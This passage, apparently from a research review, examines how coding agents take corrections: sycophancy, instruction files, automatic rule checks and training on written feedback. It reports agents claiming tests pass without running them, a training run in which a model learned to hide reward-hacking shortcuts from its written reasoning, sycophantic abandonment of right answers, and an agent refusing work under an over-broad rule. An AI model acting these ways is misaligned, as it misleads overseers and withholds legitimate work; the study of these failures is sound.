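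### Does evidence make a correction safer?

The studies support only part of the ideal result, in which evidence makes the agent accept more good corrections (raising *c*) and reject more bad ones (lowering *h*).

A challenge without evidence may not correct a wrong answer. *Not One Belief* found that empty challenges turned right answers into wrong ones, while neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong answers. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, however, messages such as "Nope" led models to fix some errors. The difference probably lies in the tasks. A model can find a planted error by rereading the text, but telling it that it named the wrong composer doesn't tell it the right one. Qu and colleagues mention a similar finding that people's false beliefs tend to survive corrections given without an explanation.

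How the user presents evidence also affects whether an agent corrects its answer. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the share of wrong answers that the same note corrected was 7 to 15 points lower when it began with "I think" than when the user called it a reference note. A developer correcting an agent should therefore paste in the test output or the customer's file instead of presenting the evidence as an opinion.

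But bad evidence can persuade a model too. Fanous and colleagues found that rebuttals with citations caused the most changes from right to wrong, while simple rebuttals caused the most from wrong to right. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, models gave up 22.8% of their right answers on multiple-choice questions when peers gave a wrong answer without a reason. That share rose to 24.9% when the peers added a one-line reason and fell to 18.6% when they sounded certain.

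Seeing its own earlier calculation can also make a model less likely to change its answer after feedback, even when the calculation is wrong. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 an earlier answer with a full, correct calculation, it changed the answer only 4 to 6 percentage points more often with pushback than without. The increase was 17 to 32 points when the earlier answer had only the final number and verdict. A calculation with one planted mistake also protected its wrong answer from challenges, though Sonnet still corrected the mistake in 57% of replies to one kind of challenge and 38% of replies to another. On new problems, correct calculations did not clearly protect the answer.

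None of these experiments measured *c* and *h* for the same correction with and without evidence that the model could check. Such evidence should work better than a citation, because a mistaken correction would fail the check. For example, an agent told "Your command log contains no test run" can check the complaint by searching the log for a test command.

### Teaching a model to resist

Telling a model to stand firm can reduce sycophancy, but it can also make the model reject good corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five such instructions that required an immediate answer, and each one that clearly made models keep more right answers also made them accept fewer good corrections. The strongest, Reflection, raised the share of right answers kept on the multiple-choice questions by 7.9 points and lowered the share of good corrections accepted by 15.3 points.

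The instruction adds 7.9 × *q* points and subtracts 15.3 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of disputed answers that are right, so it produces a net gain when *q* is above about 66%. It would suit an agent that is usually right and faces careless critics, but it would be a mistake for an agent whose developer complains only after checking the log.

To avoid this trade-off, the researchers also wrote their own instruction, telling models to change an answer only for a reason they could name. It failed in the same way, gaining 4.9 points and losing 10.7. Asking models to reason step by step worked better, but only on subjects such as mathematics, where they could work out the answer. On those subjects, it raised the share of right answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections accepted by 9.6 points. It did not clearly change either share on subjects that depend on recall. Hussain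 and Nielbo divided the subjects into these two groups after seeing a similar pattern across their datasets, so the result needs testing on new subjects. It is consistent, though, with what Sonnet did when it recalculated.

Ma and colleagues tested whether training a model to accept critiques makes it accept bad ones. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model's weights to make a preferred reply more likely than a rejected one. They trained each of their four models in three ways: to keep right answers under pressure, to update when given evidence, and to do both. They then tested the models on new questions from each of the four sets.

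Training a model to accept good corrections can also make it accept bad ones, though it doesn't always. The training worked in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in 7 of those 13, the model also became more likely to give in to empty pressure. On one set of numerical problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 15.0 points more of its wrong answers after seeing a note, but abandoned 11.7 points more of its right answers under pressure.

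Training models to resist pressure made the two Llama models and Gemma more resistant on all four question sets, but it made them worse at using evidence in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers fell by 32.9 points, but its correction rate also fell, by about 50 points. Qwen3-8B, which had resisted pressure best before the training, became less resistant on all four sets.

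Training on both kinds of example worked better, but by the researchers' count, the two abilities improved together in only 9 of the 16 combinations. In the best case, on questions about obscure people and works, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned right answers 46.9 points less often and corrected wrong ones 13.5 points more often. Ma and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that many of the same components were active in both behaviors, which may be why training one so often affects the other. The models are small and the conversations last only two turns, so developers with larger models and more varied examples might separate the two behaviors better.

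### When the words change and the conduct does not

A correction can be right and produce exactly the intended change without fixing the fault. This can happen when the feedback scores what a model writes about its work instead of the work itself.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. In training, a model can learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. The model in this run was not part of any product.

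Over the course of the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone who checked only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

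Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how large the hidden change could be. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start, about 11 of them silent, became 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. The estimate is rough because the solution features are a sign of shortcuts, not a count of them.

For comparison, Google did a similar run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is fair evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty led to more shortcuts, because the published comparison covers only what the model wrote, and models can learn more shortcuts during training anyway. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the first run as an example of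 why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

If a program penalizes the words "I'll hard-code the expected value", the model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by leaving out the words. Leaving out the words is often easier, which is enough to explain the result without assuming that the model intends to deceive. To favor the honest solution, the penalty must also depend on what the code does.

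### Aiming the correction at the work

A developer's message in a conversation can't train an agent to hide its shortcuts the way the penalty did, but it can be just as ambiguous about what should change. After "Don't tell me the tests pass when you haven't run them," the agent could run the tests, or it could write "The fix should work now" and still not run them. Either response removes the false claim. "Run the test suite before you report, and include its output" specifies a change in the work, and the developer can check the log to see whether the agent ran the tests.

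The danger is greater when a company turns users' reactions into training rewards, as Cursor does. If users complain when the agent admits it skipped tests and thank it when it makes the work sound finished, training could favor reassuring reports over tested code. No published experiment seems to have measured this effect in coding agents. Basing the reward partly on the command log would make the effect less likely.

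Feedback can also discourage honesty if a developer objects to an agent's admission of a fault instead of the fault itself. If an agent reports, "I did not run the tests," the fault is the missing test run, and the admission is worth keeping. Replying "Thanks for telling me. Run them now" corrects the work without discouraging the admission.

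## Does a correction carry over to the next task?

A developer who gets the agent to run the tests on Monday may have to ask again on Tuesday, because the new session starts without Monday's conversation in its context. For a correction to carry over without retraining, some program has to put it back into the context, and the agent has to follow it, which agents often fail to do.

### Files, memory stores and checked rules

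The simplest way to keep a correction is to put it in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of every session. The developer writes the rule once, and it is in the context of every later task, whether or not it applies. A file that the agent has to open itself is much less reliable. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents that got no reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Some of them wrote "all tests pass" without a check to support it.

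A memory store can hold far more than a developer would want to load every time, so when a task begins, a program searches the store for entries that resemble the request and adds only those to the context. The search can miss the entry that matters. For example, a request to repair a date import has little in common with an old complaint about test reports, so the search might not connect them. In an early system of this kind, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model infer what a user wanted from the user's edits to its drafts and reuse those inferences in similar later tasks.

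A third approach is to store the correction as a rule that states which situations it applies to, and have software outside the agent check the agent's work against it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *TellOnce* and compared it with the other two approaches.

### Having a rule and following it

Zhou and colleagues began with a small diagnostic test. They took 32 long coding sessions from one user and found 142 cases in which the user corrected something the agent had done. They turned 19 of these into test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files before finishing. The requests didn't mention the preferences being tested. The researchers built rules and memories from the other 123 cases, then ran six models under five conditions.

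| What the agent had to work with | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| A memory store (up to five entries per task) | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with scope and checks | 70.1% |

The agents still broke 45% of the preferences when they could see every rule. Removing the irrelevant rules made no difference, so the length of the list was probably not the problem. In many failures, the agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, but then didn't follow it. In others, they treated the rule as less important than finishing the task. The memory store's lower score is harder to interpret, because its search may not have found the right entry.

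Checking may not account for all of the 16-point difference between the last two rows. The last condition also spelled out when each rule applied and what would count as following it, which could have helped by itself.

The test is also very small. A difference of 16 points is fewer than five of the 29 checks for the average model, and running six models on the same 29 checks provides much less information than 174 different checks would. The preferences all come from one person, and the researchers chose ones that had repeatedly caused friction. The gap between having no rules and having checked rules is large enough to take seriously, but the exact percentages are weak evidence about other developers.

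### From a complaint to a check

If the developer types, "From now on, run the test suite before you report a test result," TellOnce first has a language model read that message alone and decide whether it might contain a lasting correction. The model leans toward yes when in doubt. If the answer is yes, the system reads the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to. "Run the test suite now and correct your report" should not pass the first check, because it concerns only the current task.

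The system then determines the rule's scope from the developer's own words. This rule applies when the agent is about to report a test result, and nothing in the message limits it to one project. If the meaning or scope stays unclear, the system doesn't activate a rule. Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 constructed instructions, which are less messy than real complaints. The system accepted 113 of the 120 lasting instructions. It accepted none of the 48 that applied to a single task and none of the 24 that left it unclear when they applied.

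Next, the system compares the new rule with its existing rules. Perhaps the developer once said, "Run only the tests for the files you changed, because the full suite takes 40 minutes." The new message doesn't make clear whether that limit still applies. TellOnce can revise, replace or add rules, but it removes a requirement only if the user explicitly takes it back, so the agent could end up with both rules. The system chose the right kind of update in 15 of 16 cases from real correction logs, but it also picked the right older rule in only 13.

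The system then tries to build a check. A simple requirement such as a word limit can become ordinary code. The rule about tests has a condition, so a language model must compare the report with the recorded commands. Before using the check, the system writes three to nine sample cases, such as a report of passing tests after a real test run, the same report with no test run, and a report that doesn't mention tests. A separate model call labels these cases without seeing the intended answers. The system activates the check only if those labels match the intended answers and the check gives the right result on every case. Otherwise the rule stays as text, or inactive if its meaning is unclear. In a trial with 31 rules, the system correctly declined to build checks for the 19 it had no way to judge, and produced working checks for 8 of the other 12.

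When the agent finishes a later task, the surrounding software checks the report before delivering it and returns an unfounded report for revision. The agent gets up to three revision requests for each message from the user, and can appeal a judgment once by supplying evidence. After three requests, the software delivers the report and records any remaining violation. If the software failed to record the agent's commands, the check returns "unknown" and doesn't block the report.

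### Does the gain come from the rule or the check?

In the main experiment, three simulated users with fixed preferences corrected agents during learning tasks. Zhou and colleagues then froze the stored rules and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. In ClawArena, agents answer questions and edit files while the information they work from keeps changing. In MemoryArena, they plan trips for groups of travelers. The table gives the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem is the memory system that came closest to TellOnce.

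| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's rules as text only | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
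| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Most of the improvement came from putting clearly written rules into the context. On MemoryArena, the written rules accounted for nearly all of it. For Luna, they produced 42.2 points of the 42.9-point drop in violations. On ClawArena, checking and revision reduced violations by another 15 to 16 points for each model. That was about a quarter of the total improvement for Luna and Sol, and slightly more than half for Haiku, which mostly didn't follow the rules when it had them only as text. Outside enforcement therefore seems to matter most when the agent doesn't follow a rule it already has.

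These shares are rough, because results varied a good deal among the three simulated users, and TellOnce used extra computation that the researchers didn't match in the other methods. Enforcement also left many violations in place. Even with checks, Luna broke a preference on more than a third of the ClawArena questions.

Separate software learned the rules while the agent's weights stayed the same, so the agent itself did not learn by the standard applied to people. It would presumably go back to its old behavior without that software.

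Following the users' preferences didn't make the agents better at the tasks. TellOnce changed task scores by between −1.6 and +0.7 points compared with no memory, which could easily be chance. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) similarly reports that agents followed instruction files well but didn't solve significantly more coding tasks.

Zhou and colleagues did find some improvement on SWE-Together, the set of recorded coding sessions with a simulated developer. TellOnce learned from 60 of the tasks and was tested on the other 49. Before any new feedback, Luna's first version of the code scored 38.2 with TellOnce and 36.4 without it, and Sol's scored 38.6 and 37.0. By the end of the conversation, Luna scored 58.2 with TellOnce and 57.6 without it, and Sol scored 68.2 and 62.8. The first version is the better measure of carryover, because the later scores also depend on new feedback about the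 current task. The gains there were small, less than two points, perhaps because most of what a developer says about one bug doesn't help with the next.

A second experiment found a larger benefit from enforcement. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turned the rules in instruction files into programs that block forbidden commands and inspect the agent's code. On 300 bug-fixing tasks, 67.0% of final patches broke no rules when the agent had the rules only as text, and 88.3% broke none when it also received messages from the checks. Criticism from a second language model lowered the figure to 50.3%. But Sharma scored every patch with the same checks that agents in the enforcement condition had to satisfy, and people who reviewed a sample of the violations flagged by the checks agreed with only 83% of them. Part of the gain may therefore come from agents satisfying faulty checks. The checks did not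 reduce the share of bugs fixed, which rose from 53.0% to 57.3%.

### Do agents keep following a rule?

Most developers rely on an instruction file without any checks. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested 2,053 rules from such files against code that agents had contributed to public projects. Compliance per rule averaged 59.8%, but agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time and 37.3% of them never. A developer who sees the agent obey a few rules therefore can't assume that it obeys the rest.

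Some of this split is due to thin evidence, because half the rules applied to three or fewer of the changes. But the split remained when Voria and colleagues kept only rules that applied to at least five. A bigger weakness is that a language model wrote the programs that did the testing, and only 71% of those in a sample measured their rule correctly. The method also can't test a rule such as "run the test suite", because the saved code doesn't show whether the agent ran it.

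Voria and colleagues also had no baseline, so some agents may have "followed" a rule by doing what they would have done anyway. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) gives an idea of how common this is by comparing compliance in up to five commits (saved sets of changes) before and after developers added or changed each of 160 rules. Compliance averaged 49.1% before the change and 72.1% after it, so the projects already met these rules about half the time. It peaked at 76.0% in the commit that made the change, then fell to about 65% by the fourth and fifth commits after it. The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise could have come from developers watching more closely for a fault that had just annoyed them.

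Agents can also become less likely to follow a rule within a single session. For *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, most of them with a rule to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents never wrote this comment without the rule, so every instance was a response to it. The odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. At that rate, an agent that complied 80% of the time at first would comply about 69% of the time ten functions later.

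The decline was uneven. McMillan found a steep drop in one of the three longer tasks and no overall decline in another, and much of the loss came within the first three or four functions. He noticed the pattern only while analyzing the data, and most of the sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a leading model. If the effect is real, it favors checks that run late in the work. For example, a message about a missing test run reaches the agent just as it tries to send its report, no matter how long ago it read the instruction file.

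The file's length and the rule's position in it seem to matter less than developers might expect. McMillan found no detectable difference between files of 25 and 500 lines, or between putting the rule at the top, middle or end.

### Rules that reach too far

A correction can also carry over too broadly. Sharma's system deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly. Given the rule "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing code packages), it blocks three rival tools throughout the project, though the developer may have meant only one folder. Sharma argues that a developer can easily correct a rule that is too strict, while violations that nobody catches accumulate.

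Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, recorded how such rules worked in his own files over six weeks. One check meant to stop dangerous commands also blocked a harmless edit that quoted one. Another rule required the agent to stop and ask before doing nonessential work close to a deadline. When he later replayed old tasks, the computer's clock made past deadlines look imminent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the rule and declined to work in 7 of 30 runs, a situation the rule's author hadn't foreseen.

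Stating a rule's scope helps, but the software still has to recognize when the rule applies. When TellOnce's library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the share of relevant rules it gave the agent fell from 93.3% to 80.0%. Of the rules it gave the agent, the share that were relevant fell from 84.8% to 70.2%.

The wording of a correction can reduce the risk that the agent applies it too broadly. "Always run the test suite" would make the agent run every test even after fixing a spelling mistake in the documentation. "Run the test suite before you report a test result" applies only when the agent is about to make a claim that the tests could contradict.

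### Conflicting and outdated rules

Contradictory rules made little difference to compliance in McMillan's experiment. In some sessions, a second file prohibited ordinary comments inside functions, which contradicted the rule about `// @tracked`. Compliance was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. The agents may have treated the specific rule as an exception to the general one, so two equally specific rules could still reduce compliance.

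A conflict between an old rule and the current code seems more dangerous. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu tested Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the agents followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a one-sentence fix. If the developer's rule names a test command that the project has since replaced, the agent may well keep using the old one.

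Other rules become unnecessary because models improve. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures with and without the fix he had adopted for each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three of them it avoided the old mistake even without the fix. In the fourth, the fix was an automatic check. The model left outdated numbers in the documentation in all three runs without the check, and in neither of the two runs it finished with the check. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, badly overestimated how long a task would take in two of three runs without a written rule against doing so, and in two of three runs with the rule. With so few runs, these results are only suggestive.

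Developers seldom remove rules they no longer need. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* reports a survey of 99 developers, 78% of whom said they changed their rules to correct an agent's mistakes. In the projects studied, about two-thirds of such changes added a new rule. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed almost 250,000 instructions in 1,867 projects and found that the average file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti explains that people forget why a rule is there and are afraid to remove it.

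To test this explanation, Chakrabarti had language models maintain a set of instructions over 51 rounds, using feedback on how well another model followed hidden requirements. Without notes on why each instruction existed, the sets grew to about three times the necessary length. With notes, they were 1.4% too long, and the other model met just as many of the requirements. That model never saw the notes, so the notes worked by helping the models maintaining the instructions decide what to delete.

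This is a good argument for the longest of the developer's five corrections, the rule that ends "because I merge the code on the strength of your report and nobody checks it after me." If the team later adds a program that rejects any report not backed by a test run, whoever maintains the instruction file will know from the stated reason that the rule can be removed. Chakrabarti's experiment doesn't show whether giving the reason also makes an agent more likely to run the tests.

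## How can written feedback be trained into a model?

Unlike instruction files and automatic checks, training changes an agent's weights. But most training uses rewards, which contain much less information than a developer's written feedback. In 2026 several teams trained small open models on written feedback itself. The models' first answers improved greatly on logic puzzles and slightly in mathematics, but one widely cited gain in programming held only for problems the model had trained on.

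### One number for a whole attempt

Suppose a company is training a coding agent to repair date functions. The agent makes eight attempts at one repair, and two pass the tests. Under GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the standard method in this research, each passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and each failing attempt gets 0. The training program subtracts the group's average, here 0.25, so the passing attempts score 0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. It then adjusts the model's weights to make every token of the passing attempts more likely and every token of the failing ones less likely.

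A failing attempt might contain 40 good lines and one bad one, and the score of −0.25 applies equally to all 41. The method still works, but it needs many attempts, over which the bad line appears mostly in failures while the good lines also appear in successes. A critique such as "Line 12 reads the month before the day" locates the fault from a single attempt.

Rewards don't help when every attempt in a group fails, because the average reward is then 0 and so is every score. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, calculate that if a model succeeds with probability ε, it takes on the order of 1/ε attempts before rewards reliably point training in a useful direction. That is roughly a thousand attempts for a problem the model solves once in 1,000 tries.

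### Fine-tuning on revised answers

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues introduced an early way to train a model on written feedback. The model answers a question, receives feedback and writes a revised answer. The developer keeps the revisions that succeed and trains the model to produce them from the original question alone. This can teach the model to apply the feedback in its first answers, but it makes no use of failed revisions.

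Critiques seem to add only a little when researchers use them this way. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 4,000 mathematics problems and tested it on eight sets of mathematics, science and general questions. Its average score was 30.2% before training, 32.1% after fine-tuning on its own correct answers, and 33.6% when the training answers included revisions based on critiques. With reward-only GRPO training instead, the score was 39.6%.

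### Why two-turn training can leave the first answer unchanged

An alternative is to apply reinforcement learning to the whole exchange and reward both the first answer and the revision. Song and colleagues found that this usually makes the model better at revising but hardly changes its first answers. The critique is in the context only when the model writes the second answer, so the training signal for the first answer is still a single number. The model can also raise its total reward by getting better at following critiques, without improving its first answers. Similarly, the guidance hypothesis holds that people who get feedback after every attempt may come to rely on it.

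Song and colleagues propose two remedies. One, self-distillation, treats the revised answer as an answer to the original question. If the revision scored higher than the first attempts did on average, training makes the model more likely to give it as a first answer, and if it scored lower, less likely. Failed revisions therefore also affect training, unlike in fine-tuning. The model is instructed to write each revision as a fresh solution that doesn't mention the critique, because there will be no critique in ordinary use.

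The other remedy, feedback modeling, keeps the ordinary two-turn rewards and also trains the model to predict the critique from the question and the flawed answer. This could improve first answers, even though predicting a criticism is a different task from avoiding the mistake, because the model uses the same weights for both. It can predict "You assumed that Avery tells the truth" only if those weights distinguish answers that make this assumption from answers that don't. Song and colleagues support this with a mathematical analysis of a simplified model, which shows that predicting critiques can change parts of the model that rewards barely affect. The analysis does not prove that the answers get better, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

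### When every revision succeeds

Self-distillation can also stop improving the model while its first answers may still be bad, and this problem gets worse as the critiques get better. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. If the program compares revisions with other revisions, and all of them succeed, then every score is 1 − 1 = 0 and the weights don't change.

If each of *N* revisions succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

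*p*^*N* + (1 − *p*)^*N*

With eight revisions per group and a 95% success rate, all eight would succeed or all eight would fail in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸ + 0.05⁸ ≈ 0.66), and those groups would give no update. At a 99% success rate, about 92% of groups would give none.

To avoid this, Song and colleagues score each revision against the average of the first answers. If two of eight first answers were correct, the average is 0.25, so each successful revision scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, even when all eight revisions succeed. A successful revision scores zero only when all the first answers were also correct and there is nothing left to teach. In tests on logic puzzles and mathematics, this worked better than comparing revisions with one another.

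### Large gains on puzzles, small ones in mathematics

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older model with 8 billion weights, and used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to write the critiques. The table shows the share of first answers that were right when the context contained no critique.

| Task | Before training | Rewards, one turn | Rewards, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
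|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Adding critiques to training more than doubled the accuracy of reward-only training on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path. In Knights and Knaves, the model has to work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. In Shortest Path, it has to find a route through a grid. In one Shortest Path example, the model first answered that no route existed. It answered correctly on its second attempt, after a critique identified an open square directly below the one it had reached. A reward of 0 can mark an answer as wrong without indicating a route, and models trained only on rewards tended to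 get stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid.

The gains in mathematics were much smaller. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the new methods beat one-turn rewards by 2 to 4 points. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so the rise from 5.8% to 8.8% amounts to about one more correct answer. Song and colleagues suggest that critiques help most when the test problems closely resemble the training problems. That was true of the puzzles, since the same program generated the training and test puzzles.

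Binary Matrix, where the model has to find the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero, is an exception to Song and colleagues' main argument. Two-turn rewards alone raised the accuracy of first answers to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for one-turn rewards. They don't explain the difference. The untrained model solved about one problem in 1,000, so one-turn training had almost no successes to reinforce, and the critiques may have helped the model produce some. Once it had learned a working procedure for its second answers, it could use it for its first ones too. So two-turn training doesn't always leave first answers unchanged.

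Part of the benefit may come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from the written form of its feedback. But two-turn training had the same critiques and did much worse on two of the three puzzles, so how training uses the critiques matters. Their content mattered too, since self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced them with a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect.

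Feedback modeling's small advantage in mathematics may not be reliable. When Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 39.1%, slightly below the 39.6% for reward-only training. But they were comparing it with their own method, which they may have tuned more carefully.

### Saving critiques for the problems that rewards can't teach

Li and colleagues propose a method that uses critiques only when every attempt in a group fails. If only some attempts succeed, the program trains on rewards as usual, and if all succeed, it moves on. If all fail, another model summarizes what went wrong, and the model in training tries again with this summary in its context. The program then trains on any mixture of successes and failures among the new attempts. If the new attempts all succeed, it compares them with the old failures, which is another way to avoid losing the training signal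 when all attempts earn the same reward.

This method averaged 46.3% on the eight sets, 6.7 points above reward-only training. Some of the updates kept the critique in the context. By Song and colleagues' argument, those updates should mostly improve revisions, but scores on single attempts also rose, as they did in Binary Matrix.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also uses critiques where rewards are uninformative. The program puts all the failed attempts and critiques into one context and has the model write new answers. If the original group contained no success, a successful new answer replaces one failure. With seven failures and one success, the average reward is 0.125, so the success scores 0.875, each failure scores −0.125, and training can continue.

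After this training, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.2 on tests of general conversation and writing, compared with 40.9 for the best rival method. Nearly half of that difference came from one of the six measures, a comparison of answers adjusted for length. The lead was only 2.2 points with Qwen3-8B, a stronger model of about the same size, so a gain as large as Llama's is probably not typical.

### Scoring every token of an answer

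*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which uses feedback to re-evaluate the answer the model has already written. All the methods above instead have the model write a second answer.

After the model answers a question, the program adds feedback to the context and calculates how likely the same model now is to write each token of that answer. The feedback can be an error message, a successful attempt at the same problem by the same model, or both. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include *n*." Most of the code stayed about as likely as before, but the part with the mistake, which set the end of the range, became much less likely, even though the model had not seen a corrected version.

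Each token's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

score = ln(probability with feedback ÷ probability without feedback)

Suppose the coding agent writes "All tests pass" without running them, and the word "pass" has a probability of 0.6. With the message "You never ran the tests" in the context, its probability falls to 0.03. The score is ln(0.03 ÷ 0.6) ≈ −3.0, so training makes the word less likely in that position. A word whose probability stays the same scores 0, so training doesn't push it in either direction. GRPO would give every token in the report the same score.

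SDPO also scores likely tokens that the model didn't write. At the point where the agent began its report, the feedback might raise the probability of starting a test command from 0.05 to 0.5, a score of about +2.3. Raising this probability is more useful than lowering the probability of "pass", which could lead the agent to write a vaguer report and still not run the tests. No published experiment seems to have checked which change this training would produce in coding agents.

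On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. Scoring individual tokens accounted for only part of the gain. SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the scores over each attempt, which gave all its tokens the same score, as GRPO does.

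SDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller for weaker models. It was slight for the smallest Qwen3 models, and SDPO did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This makes sense because SDPO trains a model to imitate what it does with the feedback in its context, so a model that can't use the feedback there has nothing good to imitate. Adding ordinary rewards to the scores helped the smallest Qwen3 model considerably.

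Models not trained to follow instructions can do much worse. According to *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO reduced the score of one such version of Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems to 0 within 20 training steps. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes that a model must be able to use a diagnosis in its context before it can learn from one in this way. In this reference's terms, uptake may be a precondition for internalization.

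### A gain that didn't extend to new problems

The comparison between 48.8% and 41.2% is seriously flawed because Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on the same 131 problems they later tested it on. Training used half of the test cases for each problem, and the final evaluation used all of them. The comparison can show whether a program that passes some tests for a problem also passes others, but not whether the model has become better at programming.

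In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with half of the problems kept out of training. They trained each model four times with each method, for 200 steps each time. The table gives the average change in percentage points. The first column of results uses test cases that the models had not trained on.

| Model | SDPO, problems in training | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
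|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO made the models much better at the problems they had trained on and either no better or worse at others. The models had internalized the feedback, but they had mostly learned how to solve those particular problems, like the students in Thompson's study who improved only on the questions they had received feedback on. After SDPO, the larger Qwen model also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem, which is consistent with memorization.

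GRPO had some of the same weakness. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 20 points on the training problems but only 3.7 on new ones. So with around 65 problems to learn from, neither method produced much general skill, though GRPO did at least improve results on new problems. It also overtook SDPO on the training problems for both Qwen models after about 160 steps, twice as many as in the original comparison.

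The science results were similar. Hübotter and colleagues tested on held-out questions in each subject, and SDPO still beat GRPO, 70.2% to 66.6% on average across science and tool use. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps, the two methods scored about the same on new questions in the training subject (66.1% and 67.0% on average). But SDPO training in any one of four sciences lowered the average score in other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO training raised it by about 1 point. After training on tool use, however, SDPO did slightly better than GRPO in other subjects.

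The same problem doesn't explain the puzzle results from Song and colleagues, who tested on 200 puzzles outside the training set. Their method also uses rewards to decide which revisions to learn from, while SDPO trains the model to imitate its own responses to feedback in context, whether or not they are right. That difference could explain why their method carried over to new problems better than SDPO did, but this is a guess because the two teams used different tasks.

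### Copying the confidence of someone who has the answer

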